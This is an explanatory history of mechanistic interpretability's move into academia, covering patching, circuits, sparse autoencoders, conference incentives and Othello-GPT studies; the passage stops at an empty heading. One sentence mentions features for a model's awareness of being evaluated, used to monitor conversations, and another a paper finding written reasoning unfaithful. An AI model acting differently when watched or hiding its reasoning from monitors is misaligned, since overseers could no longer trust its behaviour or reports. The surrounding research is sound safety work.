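# How mechanistic interpretability became an academic field

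## What mechanistic interpretability is and how academic research works

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts and computations that cause its behaviour. A neural network gets its working rules from training on data, not from a programmer. Its developers design the training but, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), almost never understand the mechanisms that come out of it. Researchers therefore treat the finished network much as an engineer treats an unfamiliar machine: they take it apart, guess what each part does, and test the guesses. (The word "mechanistic" has competing senses, four by the count of Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*; the definition above is close to the narrowest, which requires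 a claim about causes.)

Much of the research in mechanistic interpretability began in company teams and on internet forums, and universities took it up from about 2022. Universities reward different kinds of research than companies and forums do, so a reader needs to know both the methods and how academic careers work.

### Inside a language model

An English speaker will complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually does too. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called this the indirect object task. The sentence names two people and repeats one of them as the giver, and the model has to supply the other.

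GPT-2 small splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block that transforms the numbers at each position separately. Every component adds its results to the running total at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, where a higher score means a higher probability.

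A network's weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. Together they make up the model internals.

Wang and colleagues measured performance on the task by subtracting the score for the wrong name from the score for the right one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, which corresponds to giving "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The task has stayed in use partly because its single-token answer is easy to score and the experimenter can vary names, places and objects one at a time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives both reasons for choosing it, and adds that there is already a literature to compare results against.

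### Reading the activations

A single unit, or neuron, may respond to several unrelated things, so trying to work out what makes each one respond often fails. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (a particular weighted combination of many units, or sometimes just one unit) that stands for a concept. In the apple sentence, one candidate feature would be a direction along which the activations move when a name has already appeared.

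A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from activations. To look for the "repeated name" feature, one could save the activations at the second "John" in a thousand sentences and at a name that hasn't appeared before in another thousand, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about whether a name is repeated. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe only detects a correlation. Even concluding that the information is present requires careful experimental design. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that early probing studies without proper design appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

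A researcher using a probe must pick the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It is called "sparse" because only a handful of entries should be active at once, though the dictionary may hold many thousands. The researcher then inspects the text on which each entry is active and names it. Company teams use these tools on their own products. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe safety researchers picking out features for distress or a model's awareness of being under evaluation, among other things, and using them to monitor other conversations. But an SAE shares the probe's weakness, since an entry that is active at every repeated name may still play no part in choosing the answer.

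### Changing the activations

Activation patching directly tests whether an activation has a causal effect on a model's output. The experimenter replaces the activation with the value it had on another input and checks whether the output changes. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), whose browser tool *PatchLens* lets non-experts try the method, describe it as an experiment with two prompts and three runs.

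Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether one attention head matters for the apple sentence. In the first run, the experimenter gives the model a sentence with the same grammar but no repeated name, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to", and saves that head's output. In the second run, the experimenter uses the original sentence and records the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The third run uses the original sentence again, but the experimenter replaces the head's output with the saved value and lets the model compute everything else as usual. If the logit difference drops sharply, the head was carrying information about these names that the answer depended on. If it barely changes, either the head carried nothing relevant or another part of the model could do its job.

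Repeating this for all 144 heads shows which ones matter. Wang and colleagues used a stricter variant, path patching, which separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them pushed the model towards the right name and two pushed it away, which was surprising because the model performed the task almost perfectly.

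The choice of second sentence determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes several options for this task. Swapping in new names while keeping the pattern ("Alice and Bob ... Bob") locates the parts that hold the names themselves. Keeping the names but changing the giver from John to Mary locates the parts that track which name is the right answer and where it appears in the sentence. Neither experiment would detect a head that only registers that a person's name should come next, because that is true of both sentences in each experiment.

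The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from the altered sentence into the original tests whether a part is necessary, by checking if the behaviour breaks without it. Copying from the original into the altered sentence tests whether restoring that part alone is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give very different results. If the output needs both part A and part B, breaking either one does damage, but restoring only one achieves nothing. If either part is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back but breaking one has no effect, so a researcher who only tries breaking parts one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

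*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which a model's parts connect linearly and its output depends on them through a cubic polynomial. In this case, patching one part at a time misses 30% of the dimensions of that dependence when there are two parts and 71.4% when there are five.

### A circuit for the task

A circuit is a small set of model parts, and the connections between them, that together produce one behaviour. A person could complete the apple sentence in three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small does roughly this, and identified the heads responsible. One group of heads detects that "John" has appeared before. A second group, acting at the end of the sentence, uses that signal to direct attention away from "John". A third group, the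 "name mover" heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads, including four more groups in supporting, opposing or backup roles.

Researchers usually check a proposed circuit by measuring its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces what the full model does. Wang and colleagues kept their circuit running but replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information the task needs. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

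That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the correct answer, came even closer to the full model's score. When the researchers disabled all the name mover heads in the full model at once, performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads that are normally idle took over. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently, and found gaps as large as 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit includes only attention heads, but the model can't do the task without any of the other blocks after the first layer. The 2022 circuit is therefore a detailed but partial account of one behaviour in one small model, as the researchers acknowledged.

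This work has also typically taken a lot of time and several researchers, as Haklay, Prakash and colleagues note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). They built an AI agent to do part of it. The results of such analyses can depend on judgement. One published analysis of the indirect object task in a different small model had labelled a head as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

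### How academic machine learning rewards work

The publications that count most in machine learning are usually papers at a few large annual conferences, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), rather than journal articles, as in most sciences. These conferences follow a fixed calendar. For ICML 2026 in Seoul, researchers had to submit papers by 28 January and learned the outcome on 30 April. Papers could be at most eight pages, not counting references and appendices. Researchers often revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference.

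Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. ICML tells authors to leave out acknowledgements, grant numbers and links to public code, which might identify them. Reviewers have about four weeks. They rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. According to ICML's instructions to reviewers, even a "weak accept" paper should contain something that others are likely to build on. Most reviewers are also authors, since nearly every submission must supply a reviewer. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a conference track for refutations and critiques, describes reviewers as unpaid volunteers or conscripts with too little time for rigorous scrutiny.

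Workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single topic, run alongside the main conference, and ICML wants them to lean more towards new ideas and open problems. Workshop papers can be archival or non-archival. An archival paper appears in published proceedings, counts as a publication, and cannot appear again elsewhere. Authors can present a non-archival paper, collect comments, and still send it to a conference or journal. According to its *Call for Papers* for 2026, BlackboxNLP, a long-running workshop on interpreting language models, accepts archival papers of up to eight pages after double-blind review, and two-page non-archival abstracts that may describe unfinished work. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is wholly non-archival, according to *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), and is open both to papers that ICML has already accepted and to work that nobody has yet reviewed.

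*The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) calls acceptance at a top conference the signal for hiring, tenure (a permanent post), awards and funding. The funding comes largely as grants, which government agencies or foundations award for a proposed project over a fixed term. Professors use grants to pay for doctoral students and computing. The students do much of the research and have a few years to finish projects that are good enough to publish. They also face more risk than professors, because a student with two submissions can't rely on lucky acceptances to offset unlucky rejections the way a professor with many submissions can. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026), an essay about the neighbouring field of software engineering, repeats the saying that it takes "10 good papers" to get a good academic interview. The number is folklore rather than a measured threshold,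 but students plan around it.

Such a system favours some kinds of work over others. ICML tells reviewers that new insight from evaluating existing methods is as valuable as a new method. But the BlackboxNLP organisers write that studies reproducing earlier interpretability results are typically hard to publish, and they have set up a special track for such studies. Counting papers also encourages researchers to split their work into more papers. For 2026, ICML tightened its rules against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of submissions with small variations on one theme.

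### Publishing from a company

A company interpretability team can skip all of this. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, posts much of its interpretability research on its own website, at whatever length and stage of completion it likes. In the June 2026 updates, the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and says that some are minor points it will probably never write a paper about. One item described an SAE trained on the average of a whole conversational turn instead of on single tokens. An AI judge preferred its features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out one turn from ten (74%, against 95% for an ordinary SAE). The team posted this mixed result as a short note, linked to a fuller paper, and said it was excited to use the method.

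Company researchers also submit to conferences, and the software engineering essay applies its ten-paper saying to industrial jobs as well. A student can post a result as quickly as Anthropic can, since ICML lets authors put a preprint online before review, but the student cannot build a career on posts alone. A company team answers first to an employer that wants to understand its own models, and can spend a year on a question that yields no paper. It also doesn't have to satisfy anyone outside the company before it publishes.

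Research that began in companies could change for better or worse when it moved into academia. Outside reviewers might demand better controls and fairer comparisons, which the field had lacked. Researchers who need to publish steadily might equally favor problems like the indirect object task, with a small public model, a one-word answer and a score to report, whether or not those problems are the most worth solving.

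## How the work entered universities, 2020 to 2023

The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" first appeared in public in 2020, in a series of web articles by OpenAI researchers called the Circuits thread. Chris Olah, who coined the phrase, was working on computer vision. At the time, researchers usually explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence the answer. Many of Olah's colleagues distrusted them. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted a separate name for the goal of working out what algorithm a network's weights carry out.

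The thread ran until April 2021 on Distill, an online journal known for its interactive figures. Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and started a second series there, about language models. The community around this work rarely wrote conference papers. Until mid-2023, its members mostly shared results on blogs, on Discord and Slack chat servers, at invitation-only workshops, and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where a post reached the right readers within a day. Many members came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they were persuaded that language models could threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger.

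Academics had their own reasons to avoid mechanistic interpretability. One forum commenter reported in 2023 that experienced academics tended to find its goals overly ambitious. Researchers whose careers depend on a steady supply of cited papers usually choose projects that are more likely to succeed.

### Whether to publish at all

Some researchers chose not to publish because they feared that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more powerful ones. A comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post from this period, traces the debate partly to H3, a language model architecture whose designers had drawn on interpretability findings. The post argued that H3 would probably not speed up AI much but showed that the risk was real, and concluded that most good interpretability research should not be published. The commenter was not persuaded,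 arguing that almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks eventually loses to simpler designs.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, took a position between the two. They accepted that understanding a system makes it easier to improve, much as better biology led to better medicine. But most advances in AI had come from high-level insights plus trial and error, and they could cite only a couple of cases where interpretability had contributed to one. This did not reassure them much, because a tool that is too weak to improve a model is probably also too weak to make one safe, so the lack of harm might only mean that the field hadn't achieved much yet. They also expected a few publications to account for most of the impact, which makes earlier harmless papers poor evidence about a more important one. They recommended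 "differential publishing", in which researchers first show risky results to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely.

They also collected opinions from other researchers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, wanted a large interpretability community whose members shared their work freely, but only with each other, and promised not to use the results to make AI more powerful. Neel Nanda, who had worked on interpretability at Anthropic, wanted a large field that included academics, and accepted that some of them would be excited about making models more capable. He thought the choice of research project mattered much more than the decision to publish, since work that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made a similar point and added that many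 interpretability techniques make models perform worse, which is a reason to publish them.

The most direct case for recruiting academics came from a commenter who taught mathematics students at the University of Melbourne. The commenter argued that people with the skills for interpretability can also do capabilities research, and that academics will publish something either way. Colleagues in the department were already writing many papers for the big machine learning conferences. If some of them switched to interpretability, they would probably favour topics with both safety and commercial uses, but the commenter thought this would still be an improvement. Another commenter compared interpretability to open-source software, which gets better because thousands of users complain, fix things and add features. If progress depends on that kind of tinkering rather than one brilliant insight,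 secrecy is very harmful. A third objected that if people who work on capabilities are the source of prestige, they will give the most prestige to whatever work helps them.

Nobody in this exchange had good data on how much published interpretability work had helped either side, so they argued from forecasts. In practice, those who favored publishing were already prevailing. Chan had co-authored one of two mechanistic interpretability papers that a leading conference had accepted in January 2023.

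### The first two papers through review

The conference was the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which ranks alongside ICML. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview* lists 4,955 submissions and 1,575 acceptances, or 32%. According to lecture notes from Skoltech, a Russian technical university, each paper gets at least three reviews, an area chair summarises them, a senior area chair confirms the summary, and the programme chairs release the decision. ICLR posts its reviews on a public website, OpenReview.

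Wang and colleagues wrote one of the two papers, the study of the indirect object task. According to Bau Lab's teaching page *Circuit Discovery*, Wang was a Harvard freshman and did the work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory.

Two of the reviews were critical. One reviewer noticed that the draft misdescribed the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", when the experiments only checked whether the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". A model could pass that test while giving both names a tiny probability. The same reviewer questioned the use of an average logit difference to compare the circuit with the full model. If the full model scores 3.5 on each of two sentences, and the circuit scores 5 on one and 2 on the other, the averages match even though the circuit is off by 1.5 both times. Averaging the absolute errors would reveal the problem, and the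 circuit does much worse by that measure.

The programme chairs said the reviewers' main concerns were a thin discussion of limitations and a few overstated claims. They told the researchers to expand the discussion and to justify or tone down the claims. The researchers did so, and someone who had helped them reply to the reviews had a better opinion of academic peer review afterwards.

Review made the paper's claims more accurate, but the harshest test of the circuit was causal scrubbing, a method Redwood developed partly in response to this project. The experimenter writes down a hypothesis about which parts of the model matter and how, then replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies this should make no difference. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left something out. When one of the paper's authors tested the circuit this way, it kept about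 50% of the model's logit difference, compared with 87% in the paper. With a more specific hypothesis about how the heads connect, it kept 22%. These results appeared in a comment on a forum post.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) began as a forum post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which Nanda and Lieberum published in August 2022. Three more researchers joined them for the conference version. Both versions study a puzzle about training called grokking. A small network is trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first it memorises the sums in its training data and fails on all others. Much later, with no change to the data, it quite suddenly starts getting the others right.

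The researchers found that the trained network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. It represents each number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, where *w* is chosen so that the angles wrap around at the right point. To add *a* and *b*, it uses the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

and a matching one for the sine. It then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct remainder. The network does this for several values of *w* and adds up the scores.

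Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it during training. They disabled one component of the rotation method in a way that should leave memorised answers mostly intact, and measured the damage. The damage grew smoothly well before the network's sudden improvement on new sums, so the network had been developing the general method all along.

Nanda and colleagues gave an oral presentation of "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" at ICLR, which placed it among the 280 submissions in its "top 25%" category. They had submitted it under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", a broad subject area that listed interpretability alongside AI safety, fairness and privacy.

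In a later self-review on the Alignment Forum, Nanda wrote that peer review had made the writing, ideas and experiments much clearer, but credited this largely to Chan, who did almost all the work of adapting the paper. Some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. Nanda found the process tedious and guessed that publication accounted for less than half of the paper's benefit to the field. A Twitter thread with about 300,000 views did more than publication to make people aware of the paper. It gained over 100 citations in less than a year, but Nanda discounted many of them as routine references showing that the field exists. This is one author's impression, but Nanda had little reason to play down the paper's success at ICLR.

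The problem Nanda and Lieberum chose also suited academia, because other machine learning researchers already cared about grokking and the model was small enough to explain completely. Nanda later warned that the techniques were specific to this kind of arithmetic and not very useful on real language models, and that readers tended to underestimate how much harder those models would be to understand.

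Neither paper came from an established university interpretability group. Three of the grokking paper's five authors listed themselves as independent. The university link was mostly through Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, who co-authored both papers, and Chan, who was also at Berkeley.

### Complaints of rediscovery

Nanda called the grokking paper the joint first on mechanistic interpretability at a top machine learning conference, which is true only among papers that used that label. University researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016. They had run the BlackboxNLP workshop since 2018, and in 2020 the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track. The new community had started in computer vision, where its aims were unusual, and then moved to language models,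 where similar aims were already common.

Once the newcomers' papers reached academic readers, the older community began to complain. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper on controlling models through their internal representations but objected that it ignored about five years of related work, including direct precedents and better baselines. These were social media posts, like most of the complaints selected by Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had themselves published in the older tradition. The complaints show that people were annoyed, but not how often the newer papers repeated earlier results.

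Nanda's 2022 guide to the field, widely read by newcomers, credited activation patching, the field's central causal test, to a paper from that year by Meng and colleagues. That paper, known as ROME, located and edited facts stored in a language model. But two groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias, and Geiger and colleagues used it to study how models handle negation, publishing their work at BlackboxNLP, the main workshop on interpreting language models. The guide also classed ROME as non-mechanistic, although ROME relied on activation patching, which the guide classed as mechanistic.

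Many NLP researchers did not know that the forums existed, and people on the forums may have taken these researchers' absence for lack of interest. In December 2023, BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability to bring the two groups together. There, Nanda conceded that the newer community had begun submitting papers to general machine learning conferences but not to specialised NLP venues.

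One obstacle was an ACL rule that protected anonymous review by barring authors from posting a paper under their names from a month before the submission deadline until the decision. This was a serious drawback for people used to sharing results immediately. ACL dropped the rule in 2024. Yet in slides for a talk that November, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that members of the newer community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations. The rule was probably not the main thing keeping them away, though less than a year is a short time for habits to change. By then they also had their own workshops.

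### Four senses of "mechanistic"

Two communities were now using similar methods, and the meaning of "mechanistic" became unclear. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses. The narrow technical sense covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. The broad technical sense covers any description of a network's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the newer community produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research in AI. The table applies these senses to three kinds of study.

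| Sense | A university linguist trains a probe | Vig and colleagues patch activations in 2020 | A forum researcher trains a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | No | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the narrow cultural sense distinguishes the two probe studies, which could use identical methods. The broad cultural sense even includes saliency maps, which Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude.

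Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which requires an explanation to trace the whole causal path from input to output. That would rule out one of the field's best-known early results, Anthropic's work on induction heads. These are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern such as "ABABA" by finding an earlier "A" and looking at what came next. The work explains this step but not how the model recognises the pattern.

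Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the cultural senses of "mechanistic interpretability" had largely displaced the technical ones. Their sorting of papers can't establish this, because they assign each paper to a community by its lead authors' background and networks, which necessarily tracks people more closely than methods. Nanda's guide is better evidence. In it, he declined to give a strict technical definition and said that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste.

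### Why academics adopted the label

By 2024 many researchers from the older tradition were calling their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that they did so because the label brought students, grants and attention.

They offer little evidence. On students, they quote one professor, Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who observed that people about to start a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. On money, they point to three funders connected with effective altruism or AI risk, which had given millions of dollars in grants. This shows that funding was available, but not that anyone relabelled their work to get it. On attention, they cite a newspaper report on student societies that discuss AI risk over free meals, and a post in which Nanda was pleased that people outside effective altruism were now using the term.

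The paper "Mechanistic?" does not count how often NLP researchers used the label "mechanistic interpretability" before and after the funding arrived, compare the success of grant applications with and without it, or interview researchers who adopted it. Nor does it rule out a simpler explanation than funding, that the results impressed academics. It says that the discovery of induction heads excited the older community and that Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders inspired many follow-up papers. Researchers who began studying circuits for those reasons would naturally have adopted the vocabulary too. Others could have adopted the label without changing their work, since its broad technical sense already described what they did.

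Their account is plausible, and the incentives they describe were real, but the evidence fits both explanations about equally well. Saphra and Wiegreffe raise the possibility that AI safety researchers might one day lose faith in mechanistic interpretability and take some of the funding with them. If academics then dropped the label but continued the same research, that would suggest that the money had been a large part of the label's appeal.

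## University research groups that took up the work, 2022 to 2026

Most of the academics who adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" already had a laboratory, students and a favourite kind of problem. They came from computer vision, the study of language, causal modelling and physics. Some younger researchers came through student groups concerned about AI risk. The methods they all brought still shape each group's work.

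### From images to language models

David Bau worked in the software industry for about twenty years, the last eleven at Google, before starting a doctorate in computer vision at MIT in 2015, according to Bau's CV. For the doctorate, Bau matched single units in image networks to things people can name, such as trees, then switched units off to see whether those things vanished from the picture. After a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, Bau moved to Northeastern University in 2022. ROME, the study of editing stored facts, came out the same year. Bau supervised its first author, Kevin Meng, who did the work as an undergraduate. The Northeastern group now studies how language models represent concepts and track which facts belong together, and it still works on image generators. It also runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service for experiments on the internals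 of very large models.

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who became known for data visualisation, run the Insight + Interaction Lab, the Harvard laboratory where Bau spent time. They led a visualisation laboratory at IBM and founded a studio before going to Google, according to Wattenberg's Harvard profile. Their group now looks for structure inside models and tries to make it visible to people who aren't researchers. Berkman Klein Center's *Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes one result, a dashboard that shows a chatbot's internal assumptions about its user's age, gender, class and race.

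Harvard has a second group, CRISP, whose background is in statistics and neuroscience. On its page at the School of Engineering and Applied Sciences, the group calls mechanistic interpretability a central focus and applies the term to brains as well as artificial networks.

### From grammar and causal models

Yonatan Belinkov's group at the Technion in Haifa came from NLP interpretability. Belinkov had trained probes on translation models to learn what they encoded about grammar, and had co-written the 2020 study of gender bias that used activation patching. The group now works on finding circuits and testing those findings. Its members include Haklay, who led the study of AI agents that analyse circuits.

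Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, who also came from NLP, is best known for studying where language models store facts. In a 2023 paper, Geva and researchers at Google traced how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by". In the earlier layers, the model gathers many facts about the company at the last token of its name. In later layers, attention heads extract the fact needed to complete the sentence.

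At the University of Amsterdam, linguists were training probes under the name "diagnostic classifiers" well before the newer mechanistic interpretability community turned to language models. Michael Hanna, a doctoral student, introduced circuit research there. In 2023 he and two colleagues found the parts of GPT-2 small that complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", where any sensible ending is greater than 32. One of the colleagues, Variengien, had worked on the indirect object task. Hanna has since concentrated on faster methods for finding circuits and on whether those circuits are faithful.

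Xipeng Qiu's NLP group at Fudan University in Shanghai had mostly built and trained language models before becoming an early adopter of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2024 it published a method for tracing circuits through SAE features without patching activations one by one. The group has also trained SAEs on a scale that few universities attempt, including a set covering every layer of an eight-billion-parameter model.

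Stanford's work drew on linguistics, logic and causal inference. Christopher Potts, a linguist who had worked on meaning, supervised Atticus Geiger's doctoral research, and the two developed causal abstraction with the philosopher Thomas Icard. In this method, the researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the network and matches each of its variables to part of the network's activations. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, changing a variable should have the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activations. This tests a whole hypothesis about how a network works, whereas a single patching experiment only shows that some part matters. Geiger later moved to Pr(Ai)²R, a small independent research group.

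Boston University's group is younger. Aaron Mueller, now a professor there, used causal methods to study how language models make verbs agree with their subjects, then became a postdoctoral researcher under Bau. Mueller specialises in comparing interpretability methods on equal terms.

### From physics and AI safety

Max Tegmark of MIT worked in cosmology before he became interested in whether machine learning could discover physical laws. His students now look for similar regularities inside language models. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes that could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. The group tends to study the geometric shape of representations, while researchers from NLP more often start from a particular linguistic task.

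Fazl Barez trained at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics and now works at Oxford, where interpretability is part of a broader AI safety programme. Barez led a 2025 paper arguing that the reasoning a model writes out does not reliably explain how it reached its answer. The Oxford work is closer to policy than most of the research described here.

Student groups also connected AI safety to these laboratories. Between January 2023 and November 2025, Bau gave six talks to AI safety groups and retreats at Harvard and MIT. Xander Davies and Max Nadeau, who had helped run the Harvard group, wrote a 2023 workshop paper with Bau and two others. It introduced a method to search for the parts of a model that carry a particular variable, and the Northeastern group was still using that method two years later.

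### A model trained on Othello moves

In Harvard's best-known early result, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence memorises surface patterns or builds an internal picture of whatever produced the sequence. They used a board game because the correct picture is the position on the board, whereas nobody can write down the correct picture for ordinary text.

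Li and colleagues chose Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. They gave the network only lists of moves such as "E3", treated as a language with 60 words, without the board or the rules.

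On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without the games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with an extra layer of processing got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe alone didn't account for the low error rate.

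A probe only shows that the information is present in the network's activations, so the researchers also changed it. They picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different disc there. If the network uses this internal board, it should then predict the legal moves for the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even on 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), which is hard to explain by memorised sequences.

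### Corrections and challenges, 2023 to 2026

The paper concluded that the internal board was nonlinear "in an essential way". Within a year, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this was wrong. The original probes had looked for black and white discs, but the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Because the players alternate, the direction that represents "black" on one move represents "white" on the next, so no single linear probe for "black" works on every move. Relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours" raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's moves by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. This method averaged 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier,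 more complicated procedure.

They also found a limit to the board explanation. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. It may use shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves.

In 2024 four researchers in a training programme run by Nanda studied how the network computes the state of the board. They found many small rules that each cover a few squares. One neuron, for example, responds to one kind of capture and updates the discs involved. They thought the network probably uses a "bag" of such rules rather than a compact general algorithm, though they couldn't rule one out.

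In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment at the University of Copenhagen with seven language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. All of them learned features that matched the board layout, with accuracies of up to 99%, so the effect is not limited to one small network.

The most serious challenge came partly from Harvard itself. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that has learned Othello uses the board when it learns something new. They assigned every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on small samples of these labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer to two move sequences that lead to the same position, and should often give different answers when the positions differ. Vafa and colleagues scored both tendencies,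 with 1 as perfect. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 on the first and 0.624 on the second. One that started from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning the game first had not helped on either measure. For four other kinds of network, learning the game first improved the first score but lowered the second.

When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one. They concluded that these networks recover just enough of the board to predict the next move.

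This result is compatible with the 2022 experiment, which showed that Othello-GPT uses a board representation for the task it was trained on. The 2025 test was also demanding. To pass it, a network must ignore everything about a game except the final position, but a network can represent the board accurately and still keep other information. Still, the result weakens the broader hope that prediction alone gives a network a general-purpose model of its world.

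Harvard's more recent work has returned to the form of the representation. The linear account needs 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (mine, yours or empty). Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that these can be built from shared parts. Their probe learns one vector *r* for each square and one vector *f* for each state, and converts the activations into a matrix *B* that combines them. It then scores how likely square *s* is to be in state *c* as

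score(*s*, *c*) = *r*(*s*)ᵀ *B* *f*(*c*).

This probe reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Lee and colleagues also recovered the linear probes from it almost exactly, which suggests that a list of independent directions left out some of the structure.

Researchers were still publishing papers on Othello-GPT in November 2026. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for signs of illegal moves in the model's activations. Their simplest detector measures how much the activations change from one move to the next. It ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of eight SAE designs raised this to about 75%. Cao and colleagues present the link between activations and illegal moves as a correlation and leave causal tests for future work.

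These corrections were possible largely because Li and colleagues released their code and weights, so anyone could test the claims on the same network. The sequence shows the value of open academic research. It also shows that a small, convenient model can hold researchers' attention for years. They were still refining their account of this network, which plays random moves in a board game, four years later.

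### How a language model tracks what characters believe

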